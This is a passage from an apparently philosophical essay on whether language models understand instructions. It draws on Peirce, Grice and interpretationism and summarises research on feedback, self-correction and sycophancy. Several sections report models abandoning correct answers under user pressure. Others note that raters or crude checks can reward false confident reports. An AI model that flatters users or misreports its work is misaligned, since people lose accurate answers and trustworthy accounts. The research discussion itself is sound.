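| Repeats the job after someone points out the last page | Archives the report | Leaves it | Archives the report |
| Does the job with a one-page letter that names the report | Leaves it | Leaves it | Archives the report |

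The tests separate all three explanations only in combination. The testers should run each test in a fresh context, since a model that can see its earlier actions may produce an explanation that fits them. They should also repeat each test with other letters and wordings, because a correct explanation can depend on a particular phrase as much as a correct action can.

On Schmidt's reading of Peirce, the readiness to act that some identify with understanding depends on an aim: if you intend this result in these conditions, do that. The model in the last column, which explains the instruction correctly but acts against it, could therefore still understand it. A clerk who wants to embarrass his employer might go through the auditors' letter and archive exactly the reports they need. He follows none of the instruction, but he could hardly choose those files so accurately without understanding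 it. If he later decided to cooperate, he would need no further explanation of what his employer wanted.

The same reasoning applies to the model only if it would comply in some circumstances, such as when the folder is going to be emptied anyway. If it explained the exception perfectly but never acted on it under any conditions, a follower of Peirce should say that it had only a habit of talking about exceptions.

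## Correction by experience

Peirce's account requires an interpreter to change its own tendencies when results conflict with them. The employee's complaint about the inventory report might change the archiving model's tendencies, depending partly on whether it alters the model's weights or only its context.

### Four kinds of correction

People use "correction" for at least four things that can happen to a language model:

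| Correction | What changes | How long it lasts | Who or what corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Weights | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Human raters, usually through a reward model |
| Training on results that can be checked | Weights | Until developers retrain or replace the model | A program that tests the response |
| A tool result during a task | Context | Until the task ends or the software drops the result | Whatever the tool reads or acts on, such as a disk |
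| A user's objection | Context | Until the conversation ends, unless the software saves it | The user |

Raters can judge only what they see. A rater who reads "I have left every report the auditors still need" without opening the archive might prefer that answer, even if it is false, to a true but more hesitant one.

When a program checks the work, code that crashes earns no reward, however well it reads. But a person still has to write the check, and a check that only counted the files in the archive would reward the model for archiving the inventory report. The podcaster Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that developers also need tasks that many copies of a model can attempt at once under identical conditions. They can copy a software repository a thousand times, but they can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, so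 they often have to build imitations of shops and email programs for this kind of training.

A tool result comes from the actual folder. If the model tries to move a file that no longer exists, it gets an error message before it issues its next command, and no person has to notice the mistake. The employee's objection is also about the actual reports, but it relies on her beliefs about the auditors, which could be wrong.

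Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that even praise during a chat does not change the model's weights. But a developer could later train on the conversation, which would make the employee's objection a human judgement used in training.

### What a reward changes

The basic rule for training on rewards is:

new weights = weights + learning rate × reward × gradient of log p(response | instruction)

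For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the logarithm of the response's probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. A positive reward therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes the response more probable. The developer chooses the learning rate, a number that controls how far the weights move.

Suppose that a model has a single adjustable score, s, and only two possible responses: it can leave the inventory report in place or archive it. Let the probability p of leaving it be

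p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

When s is 0, p is 0.5. The gradient of log p with respect to s is 1 − p, which is also 0.5. If the model leaves the report and receives a reward of 1, at a learning rate of 1, then

new s = 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

new p = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.62

Rewarding the same response again would add only 0.38 to the score and raise p to about 0.71. The increases shrink as the response becomes more probable.

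If the model archives the report and gets a reward of 0, nothing changes. A reward of −1 would raise p to 0.62, but only because there are just two responses, so making one less probable makes the other more probable. A real model has an enormous number of possible responses, and a penalty for one doesn't indicate which of the others was right.

Developers use refinements of this rule, such as GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the difference between each attempt's reward and the average. An attempt with a reward of 0 then becomes less probable if other attempts did better. But if the model archives the inventory report every time, all the attempts earn the same reward, the differences are zero, and the weights don't change. The employee could correct the model with one sentence that identifies the report, which a reward can't do because it is only a number.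 But a change in the weights can affect how the model handles other folders and auditors long after her sentence has gone from the context.

### Models checking their own work

A clerk sometimes finds his mistake before anyone tells him. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Jie Huang and others that models asked to correct their own reasoning could fail to improve it without outside feedback.

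Later work suggests that models could often correct errors but failed to do so when the errors appeared to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as coming from outside. The models then caught errors they had missed in their own output. On one set of mathematics problems, they used words that signal a correction 179.5% more often in response to outside errors than to their own. Such words were rare in the data that developers had used to train models without long reasoning, and adding a "But" or "However" made self-correction more likely.

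*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters by planting errors in their reasoning. Every model sometimes recovered within the same response, but all except R1, which was trained to reason at length, still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

A low rate of self-correction doesn't always mean that a model is bad at correcting itself. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate steps. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors. If that is right, the DeepSeek model had fewer easy mistakes to correct.

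### Acting on correct feedback

A model may fail to improve after feedback because the feedback was faulty. Jiang and colleagues ruled this out by using a program that correctly reported every remaining error. They asked 19 models for texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words or a particular word at the end of a sentence, and allowed up to eight revisions.

GPT-5.6 Sol eventually met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, managed 17.4%. Larger models didn't always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Better first drafts don't fully explain the gaps. When Llama 3.1 8B and three models of similar or larger size revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama led the others by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points.

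One model in the Qwen3 family typically left the length of its text unchanged, whether the program's instruction was to cut ten words or add twenty. Models that failed often returned an exact copy of an earlier draft.

The best current models clearly change their output when the feedback is precise and correct. But a model that did whatever it was told would also score highly on this test, because the program giving the feedback was always right.

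### Mistaken objections

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can change its answer. In unsupported yielding, it abandons a correct answer when the user objects without giving new information. In rational updating, it replaces a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answers would avoid the first but would also be incapable of the second. As the title implies, training a model to resist users' objections can make it worse at correcting wrong answers when users provide evidence.

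Older models often changed their answers when questioned. In 2023, Laban and others found that ten models reversed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked "Are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). The same paper cites Sharma and others, who traced such reversals to training that rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones. If so, human raters taught the models to accept bad corrections from users.

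More recent results vary widely. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking for help and found that models changed their answers on as many as 10–20% of questions when the student mentioned an option, though more capable models did so less often. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models with objections that had no content, using questions that had passed several rounds of screening. Gemma-2-9B changed 0.8% of its answers, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 38.6%.

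These percentages don't show why a model changed its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversation with and without the user's objection, about 760,000 times across eleven recent models. The version without the objection matters because models sometimes change their answers anyway. Some objections stated the opposite answer, while others only questioned the model's. The models most affected by one kind were often not the most affected by the other. GPT-5 mini was the most easily swayed by a contrary opinion on moral questions, but it was barely swayed on arithmetic.

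Arithmetic questions have right answers, so Huang and Zhang could use them to tell corrections from capitulations. When a user expressed a fairly confident contrary opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. It had usually redone the calculation. Without an objection, 15% of its responses showed written calculations, but under four of the six polite objections, 70–91% did, and most of those with calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Under the same contrary opinion, it switched answers in 98% of the responses that showed no calculation.

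Sonnet acted like someone who reopens the auditors' letter when the employee objects, and Haiku like someone who moves the report back because she sounds sure. Either response would have pleased her in the archive case, since she happened to be right. Most of the models, including these two, ran with their usual long reasoning off or at a minimum, so they might do better in ordinary use.

Even when Sonnet recalculated, its earlier text could still affect its answers. Huang and Zhang gave it a derivation containing an error, presented as its own, and then questioned the answer in two different ways. Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of its responses, and abandoned a sound one in only 6% and 4%. It distinguished the two fairly well, but it kept a wrong answer more often after seeing the faulty derivation than after seeing the answer alone.

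### Memory and learning after release

All these corrections took place within one conversation. Lasting change is harder because new training can overwrite what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore do most of their training in large blocks before release. *Transformer* contrasts models with the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually.

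They also have a commercial reason to keep a model's weights fixed. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, says users trust a model with fixed weights because what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different customers. The article describes Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Google reported that this method did better than a standard network on several tests, but Goodhart says it doesn't solve the problem of forgetting.

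Software can also put experience into the context by saving a model's notes or transcripts and inserting them the next time the model runs. Patel describes a bet among developers that contexts will grow long enough to hold six months of experience in a job, so that nobody will need to update the weights after release.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two approaches. They gave a model with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing queries for a single database or organising files through an app. They scored it on each task before letting it learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones. These are the average success rates for the best version of each method:

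| What carried over between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights changed by rewards | 37.0% |
| Past attempts kept in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Keeping past attempts helped most. It saved time because the model stopped looking up things it had already found out, but the model then began to skip checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a query without running one first. Adding reward training restored much of the checking. In one task, for instance, after requesting payments from roommates, only the model that also had reward training read the requests back before submitting.

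These results come from one fairly small model, and adding reward training to the best context method gained only about two points. Still, the model seems to have gotten facts about the setting from the context and something closer to a habit of checking from the rewards.

### Whether a saved note is a habit

Suppose the software saves a note after the employee's complaint, "Read auditors' letters to the last page," and adds it to the context whenever the model archives anything. The next month, the model reads all four pages of a letter and leaves the right reports in place.

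On Peirce's view, the note can't be the model's habit, because the note is a sign, which the model still has to interpret. The model could read the note and still ignore an appendix. If someone deletes the note, the model goes back to skimming, so the tendency to skim was there all along.

Hookway distinguishes two ways a person can use a concept. In the first, she consults a statement of what the concept means, and if her use departs from the statement, she should change her use. In the second, the statement only describes how she already uses the concept, so if the two differ, she should change the statement. The saved note works in the first way. If the model skims a letter despite the note, the mistake is in what it did. The second way fits a careful clerk who wrongly says that he reads only the first page of each letter, since we correct his description of himself.

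However, the employee uses a system that includes the model's memory and the software that inserts the notes, as well as the model itself. This system would now read the next hundred letters to the end, which is a general tendency that resulted from a mistake. Peirce's definition of a habit doesn't say where the habit has to be stored, and a clerk's habits can change even if the change lies in only one part of his brain. So the note is a sign for the model, but it may also be part of what gives the larger system its habit.

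The saved note would be a rather weak example of a habit, because Peirce said that habits form through repetition and the software saved the note after a single mistake. Transcripts from many attempts, like those Mirtaheri and colleagues used, come closer. It would also help to know whether the system began to read contracts and insurance claims to the end, since the note doesn't mention those kinds of documents. If it did, it would have learned something about long documents and not just followed a reminder.

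### Rehearsal and self-control

Peirce thought that imagined rehearsal could form habits, especially when it resembles a command to one's future self. A model's written reasoning can look like such a command. For example, before moving any files, a model may write "Check the last page first" and then check that page.

The clerk's rehearsal can leave him more careful even after he has forgotten the words he said to himself. The model's reasoning, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and has an effect only while it remains in the context. During reward training, reasoning can have a lasting effect, because a reward makes the whole response more probable, including the reasoning. But even then, the reasoning forms a tendency only because something outside the model rewarded the result.

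Peirce wrote in *MS 464-465* (1903), a lecture draft, that each habit of an individual is a law, and that such laws are "modified so easily by the operation of self-control". A model in use has some control over its responses, as Sonnet's recalculations show. It has much less control over its tendencies, since Sonnet can catch an arithmetic mistake today and be just as likely to make it tomorrow. A model that noticed it neglected last pages and saved itself a note about them would have some control over its later behavior, but only through a reminder. It would come closer to what Peirce had in mind if it could also write itself practice letters and use them to adjust its weights.

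Even that might not be enough. Stjernfelt (2021) explains that from about 1902 Peirce insisted that reasoning proper must be under conscious control. Peirce thought we could usually trust automatic inferences, but he didn't count them as reasoning, whether they came from a machine, an animal or an unconscious process in a person. On Schmidt's reading, the meaning of a concept also concerns deliberate, self-controlled conduct, so grasping a concept would presumably require conscious control too.

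Peirce made the restriction because nothing guarantees that an uncontrolled inference is valid. This is a good reason to require checking but a weaker reason to require consciousness, because a model that redoes a sum and finds the error has checked it whether or not it is conscious. Someone who wants to keep the word "conscious" needs to explain what consciousness adds to the checking.

### The cycle of training and use

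A defender of the dispositional account could say that we should look beyond the model in use, which is a snapshot of a longer process. In that process, the model responds, people and programs evaluate its responses, developers adjust the weights, and the next version responds differently. This cycle has general tendencies, forms them through repetition and revises them when they fail. It even has self-control, since developers compare the model's tendencies with their aims and try alternatives.

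This would also explain why fixed weights needn't prevent a model from understanding. A clerk still understands his instructions during an afternoon in which he learns nothing, and some of his learning may happen later, as his neocortex gradually changes. If the employee's complaint helps to train the next version of the model, it does correct the model, though slowly.

However, the cycle includes people who already understand what "archive" means, and they control most of it. A manager and a careless clerk may together keep perfect files, but we can infer little about the clerk from that. Similarly, when manufacturers improve tin openers after customers complain, the manufacturers, customers and tin openers together respond to experience, but we don't conclude that the tin openers understand tins.

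A defender can reply that a tin opener doesn't respond to signs at all, whereas the model can handle an instruction that nobody in the cycle has seen. This is fair, but it relies on what the model can do by itself, not on the cycle around it.

The cycle also produces a later model, but the employee asked about the one she had instructed, with whatever notes and tools it had that day. Suppose the developer releases a better version in the spring, trained partly on complaints like hers. The new version reads letters to the end, but this can't show that the old one understood her instruction in the autumn. At most, the cycle explains how a model came to have its tendencies.

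## Communicative intention as a condition of meaning

Even if the archiving model could do everything Peirce required of an interpreter, including revising its own tendencies, someone who accepts Paul Grice's account of communication could still doubt that the model meant anything when it wrote, "I have left every report the auditors still need." Grice held that meaning something requires a particular kind of intention, and a readiness to handle reports correctly isn't obviously an intention to tell anyone about them.

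### Grice's nested intentions

In "Meaning" (1957), Grice contrasted spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus's bell that mean the bus is full. Nobody means anything by the spots, but the conductor means something by the rings. Grice wanted to explain the conductor's kind of meaning, and his analysis also fits the employee's instruction. She means that the reader should archive last year's reports, apart from those the auditors need, if she writes her sentence intending that:

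1. the reader will archive those reports;
2. the reader will recognise that she intends this;
3. the reader will archive them at least partly because of recognising it.

The intentions are nested because the second is about the first, and the third is about the other two.

The second and third intentions exclude ways of influencing people without telling them anything. In one of Grice's examples, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. His plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise this intention. In another, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod openly wants her to know that John is dead, but he shows her this rather than telling her, because the head would convince her whatever she thought about his intentions.

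By this analysis, the model told the employee something only if it intended her to believe that the reports were in place, and to believe it partly because she recognised that intention. If it had no intentions, it told her nothing, but its sentence could still mean something in English if, as Grice suggested, the standing meaning of a sentence depends on what people in general intend to achieve with it.

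### What the octopus can't learn

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, build communicative intentions into their definition of meaning. They treat meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intentions. M contains every pair (e, i) where someone can use expression e to evoke intention i. Understanding e means retrieving i from it. A separate relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning in a language, called sentence meaning earlier. A listener works out i from the standing meaning, her knowledge of the situation and her guesses about the speaker. For example, when a friend says that a photographer asked him to "do a Napoleon", she needs all three to understand that he was asked to pose with a hand tucked inside his coat, because the standing meaning doesn't include that pose.

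In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages by an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually he can predict B's replies. He has never seen the things A and B write about and couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

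The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it went, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this in response to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning. When a bear then chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

The story is meant to show that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn either relation, M or C, however much form it receives. Bender and Koller support this with two other cases. One system trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. Another trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit these tests are unfair, but their point is that the training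 data lack what the tests require.

Bender and Koller allow that machines might understand language, and that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photos, from passages labelled with the relations between them, or from code that includes tests of its own results. Current training includes such material, so the argument as it stands doesn't apply to the archiving model. Bender and Koller also put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's models can answer it with usable advice. This makes the octopus a poor picture of them, but it doesn't refute an argument about form alone, because they were trained on more than form.

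The octopus also has intentions. He wants company, and he writes "Cool idea, great job!" so that A will keep believing she is talking to B. But he can't recover A's intentions. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows that a system like him wouldn't understand A, but leaves open whether a model could have intentions of its own.

### An argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do deny that models have the intentions they would need, and they draw a stronger conclusion than Grice's analysis supports:

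1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models don't have intentions or attitudes of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases about a speaker called Sita. She sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes that she is talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settled the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant a cricket bat. They add that if she had no idea which kind of bat it was, it would be very strange for her to assert the sentence, unless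 she was passing on someone else's words.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the most natural reading is that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses, we may take "she" to mean Sita. The sentence could also mean that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intentions can determine which reading is correct.

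Sita also says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall. This is true if she is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. When she says "There is something in the boot", she may mean a piece of footwear, as Canadians do, or the luggage space of a car, as British speakers do. Her intention determines which kind of English she is speaking, but there are limits to what she can intend. If she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, she has no reason to expect them to think of a car, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that she can intend "boot" to refer to a car's luggage space.

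### From ambiguous words to all words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument from ambiguous words, such as "bat", to words with a single meaning, such as "archive". An expression is just a sound or a row of marks, which could have infinitely many interpretations. Conventions give it a meaning in English, but they are arbitrary and change over time, as they did for "awful". People can communicate only if they converge on the same interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the intention of the person using an expression determines which conventions govern it on a given occasion. Without an intention, nothing makes "archive" the English word rather than an identical word in some other possible language, so its meaning depends on intention as much as the meaning of "bat" does.

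The intentions they require can be implicit, so speakers need not think about conventions whenever they speak. For example, Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to speak, that is enough for her to intend to communicate something about an animal.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from ambiguous words to all words. In the boot case, Sita's intention selects one of two existing conventions, but it doesn't follow that neither would apply if nobody had selected one. Suppose a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" when the window is empty. The sentence seems false on either reading of "bat", so we can call it false without choosing one. At worst, a text with two candidate meanings is indeterminate between them rather than meaningless.

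Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that there are infinitely many candidate interpretations, since nothing makes the model's text English. Their critics reply that the words' history in a linguistic community can make the text English without any intention on the producer's part. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that the intentions behind a model's design can give its outputs meaning and truth-value.

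### How meaningless text can be useful

If a model's answers are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like writing. If the trail looked like Sita's sentence about the bat, she would automatically read it and think of one kind of bat or the other, though she would agree that the ant had said nothing. She would be pretending that a competent English speaker had produced the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and think we give it to everything a chatbot outputs.

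Readers have good reasons to prefer some ersatz meanings to others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this account, a reader who thought of cricket bats wouldn't be misunderstanding the chatbot, because there is nothing to misunderstand. But she would take the sentence to say something obviously false, while a reader who thinks of the animal may learn something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on ersatz meaning themselves when they cite ChatGPT for the average height of a five-year-old boy in the example about Malik.

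This explains how readers benefit from a good answer, but not why models produce so many of them. An ant might write one true sentence by coincidence, but we would need another explanation if it answered questions all day. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can point out that training makes a model's outputs resemble what people write when they mean something. But when the resemblance is this reliable, comparing the model to an ant no longer helps much.

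On their account, the employee forms a false belief by treating the model's sentence to her as a colleague's report, but the sentence itself isn't false. She can still complain that the sentence misled her, but not that the model told her something untrue.

The commands the model writes are harder to describe in this way, because when it writes a command to move the inventory report, the software moves the file without anyone having to pretend anything. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from inputs to outputs that results from running it. If commands have meaning in that sense, they have it regardless of who or what writes them.

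### Reasons to deny that models have intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for their second premise mostly from how models work. Software splits text into tokens for efficiency, so the tokens often don't match units of meaning. Each token gets a fixed number, and they say that "bat" therefore has the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Developers also train the same kind of network on proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the network marks its vectors as standing for words. They also argue that the most a model could intend is to predict tokens, since that is what training rewards.

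The point about "bat" is true only of the vector the network starts from. Each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, and van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, cite evidence that the resulting vectors are sensitive to context. The other points would count against people too. We read using single letters, though they aren't units of meaning, and nerve impulses from the ear aren't labelled as coming from there. The argument from prediction is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

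Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about randomness is stronger. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes there. She could word her answer in several ways, but each would express the same belief. A model that samples its tokens may give inconsistent answers to the same question. If the archiving model reported in half its runs that the inventory report was in the folder, and in the other half that it was in the archive, no single belief would explain both answers. Models can be inconsistent in this way to different degrees, and we can find out how inconsistent a model is by running it repeatedly.

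They also imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. This is a good argument about training on text alone, but like the octopus example, it doesn't extend to training that rewards a model for what it does. If people in that community used "archive" to mean delete, they would reward a model for deleting files when told to archive them, and its weights would differ from those of a model trained by English speakers.

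### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists think that facts about a system's machinery alone can't settle the second premise. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines the view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume it will work as designed, or take what he called the intentional stance and ask what would be rational given its beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to take the intentional stance, since she can't calculate its electrical states but can ask what a good player would do to win.

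Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, identify a system's desires with the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs with whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. What the archiving model did with the twelve reports lets us attribute to it the goal of clearing out old reports while keeping the ones under audit. Its actions would have achieved this goal only if the auditors had finished with the inventory report, so the model believed, wrongly, that they had.

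The model's wider dispositions would show whether this interpretation is better than one in which the model has the goal of following the three-page rule and has no false belief.

We need more evidence to attribute a communicative intention to the model than to attribute a goal about files. Suppose the employee replies that she doesn't follow, and the model explains in other words that the reports are still in the folder. Suppose also that it would have written in French to a French colleague, and wouldn't have written at all to someone who was watching the folder. Then assuming that it wants the reader to know where the reports are helps us predict its messages. Grice's third intention needs a subtler test. If the model attached a list of the folder's contents, the list by itself would convince the employee, much as the head convinced Salome. But if the model gave its word when it had no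 list to show, and avoided claims it hadn't checked because she might stop believing it, we would have some reason to think it was relying on her recognising what it was trying to do.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* applies this kind of reasoning to names that models invent. In one case, a model used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Supposing that the model intended the two names to be equivalent can explain this use and helps to predict its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight. Those answers would be harder to explain by the details of the model's implementation.

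If interpretationism is right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise could be true and their conclusion false, because models could have the intentions that meaning requires. Dispositional and mentalist accounts would also be closer to each other. A mentalist who demands a communicative intention requires more than a readiness to act, but an interpretationist takes the intention itself to be a pattern in what the system would do. The two accounts would then disagree only about which dispositions matter. Peirce requires habits that the interpreter can revise, while Grice's requirement would amount to a pattern of behaviour directed at an audience.

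Interpretationism also challenges Grice's order of explanation, in which intentions come first and meanings depend on them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls David Lewis's task of starting from the physical facts about a stranger called Karl and working out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson set a similar task but gave the interpreter only behaviour as evidence. In both versions, the interpreter has to work out attitudes and meanings together, so she can't first establish a speaker's intention and then use it to determine what his sentence means.

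### Whether attribution is merely convenient

One could object that it may be useful to treat a system as having intentions even when it has none. Van Dijk and colleagues would say that this objection is mistaken about people, because we never observe anyone else's mental states. When we see a man running towards a bus stop, we attribute to him a desire to catch the bus because this explains what he is doing and lets us predict that he will wave to the driver. We can have the same kind of reason to say that a model "knows" one thing or "confuses" another. Whether we have such a reason depends on our purposes, and van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may need descriptions that fit better with other theories. They conclude that whether to attribute mental states to a system depends on how useful this is to us, not on whether the system actually has them.

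This is a good defence of how people talk about models, but it doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who can accept all those practical benefits as part of a useful pretence. It would also be odd if the model's sentence had a meaning for the employee, who finds it helpful to attribute intentions, but none for an engineer tracing a fault in the same model. To reject the second premise, an interpretationist has to claim that having an intention consists in fitting the interpretation well.

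David Chalmers avoids that claim in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by describing models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as having that belief. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, whereas Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. He adds that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. Congdon complains that attributing quasi-beliefs tells us little about language models in particular, because ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have them too.

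A quasi-intention may nevertheless be enough for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases. Sita's intention was able to select one reading of "bat" because it was connected with the rest of what she thought and did. The archiving model's word "left" could mean "left in place" or "abandoned". If the model later treats those reports as being in the folder, and would look for them there, its behaviour selects "left in place". The cases show that something about the producer may have to select a reading, but not that it must be an intention in a richer sense than Chalmers's.

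Vacuum cleaners remain a problem for interpretability as a theory of real belief. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that the view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists like Dennett reply that a system has beliefs only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behavior better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. We can explain a thermostat perfectly well as a switch that responds to temperature. But we couldn't predict from a comparable description of the archiving model that it would move the inventory report and leave three others, unless the description included what the model had taken from the letter.

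*AI Wellbeing* also distinguishes pure interpretationism from a supplemented version, in which being interpretable is sufficient only under certain background conditions. Someone who made consciousness one of these conditions would be a mentalist again, and their view would differ from Peirce's as much as before.

### Many characters and changing beliefs

Congdon points out that when a user tells a model to play a villain, its apparent beliefs invert at once. He thinks such a system is better described as predicting and steering than as believing and desiring. This raises a doubt about who would have the communicative intentions, since the same model can play an assistant in one conversation and a villain in another.

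Chalmers replies by attributing quasi-beliefs to a thread rather than to the model. A thread is a series of running copies of a model, each of which receives the conversation history from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which may depend on many computers around the world but is still real and usable by the shopper. On this view, the employee is dealing with the agent in her own conversation, so what a villain says in someone else's conversation is not evidence about that agent.

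Congdon objects that threads aren't well defined either. Software could in principle switch between two models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. An interpretationist can accept this, because she attributes intentions wherever she finds the right pattern of behaviour, whatever produces it.

Role-play within a single conversation is more troublesome. An actor who says "I have poisoned the king" hasn't told the audience that he poisoned anyone. If the archiving model is only playing an assistant, perhaps it hasn't told the employee anything either. But the actor's behaviour offstage shows that he doesn't believe his line, and the model may have no other behaviour that conflicts with its reports. The model also acts on real files, and someone who plays an archivist by moving a company's actual reports into its archive is doing an archivist's job.

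The other doubt is whether a model's apparent beliefs are stable enough to count as beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as an open question about models' dispositions to act. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines the argument that models lack minds because their humanlike behaviour fails to generalise, and another that explains the behaviour by different causes. It finds both powerful but not decisive. Chalmers thinks a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to work, even if a model is too inconsistent in some areas to have any quasi-beliefs there.

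Why an apparent belief changes also matters. People change their beliefs when they get evidence, so a model that does the same is easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when a user objected, behaving like a believer who finds a mistake. Attributing beliefs to Claude Haiku 4.5, however, would have done little to help predict when it gave up an answer. An interpretationist should therefore be willing to attribute a belief to one model and deny it to another, or to attribute beliefs about files to a model that has no settled beliefs about arithmetic.

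Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related objection based on work by the philosopher Grace Helton. It holds that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence, and that models can't because their weights are frozen. They reply that models learn from examples in the context. They suggest that the objection would, at most, leave models with occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given time, but no dispositional ones. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activity and dispositional attitudes in its weights, so the employee's correction could change only the occurrent ones.

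Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, connects belief with the ability to check. Someone asked whether a pot is full of water can look inside and report back, and he sees the word "belief" as originally belonging to situations like this. A simple chatbot can't do this, but he thinks we need less caution about attributing beliefs as developers add capabilities. The archiving model can look in the folder but can't inspect a pot, so there is a better case for attributing beliefs to it about files than about kitchens.

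### Recovering an intention and having one

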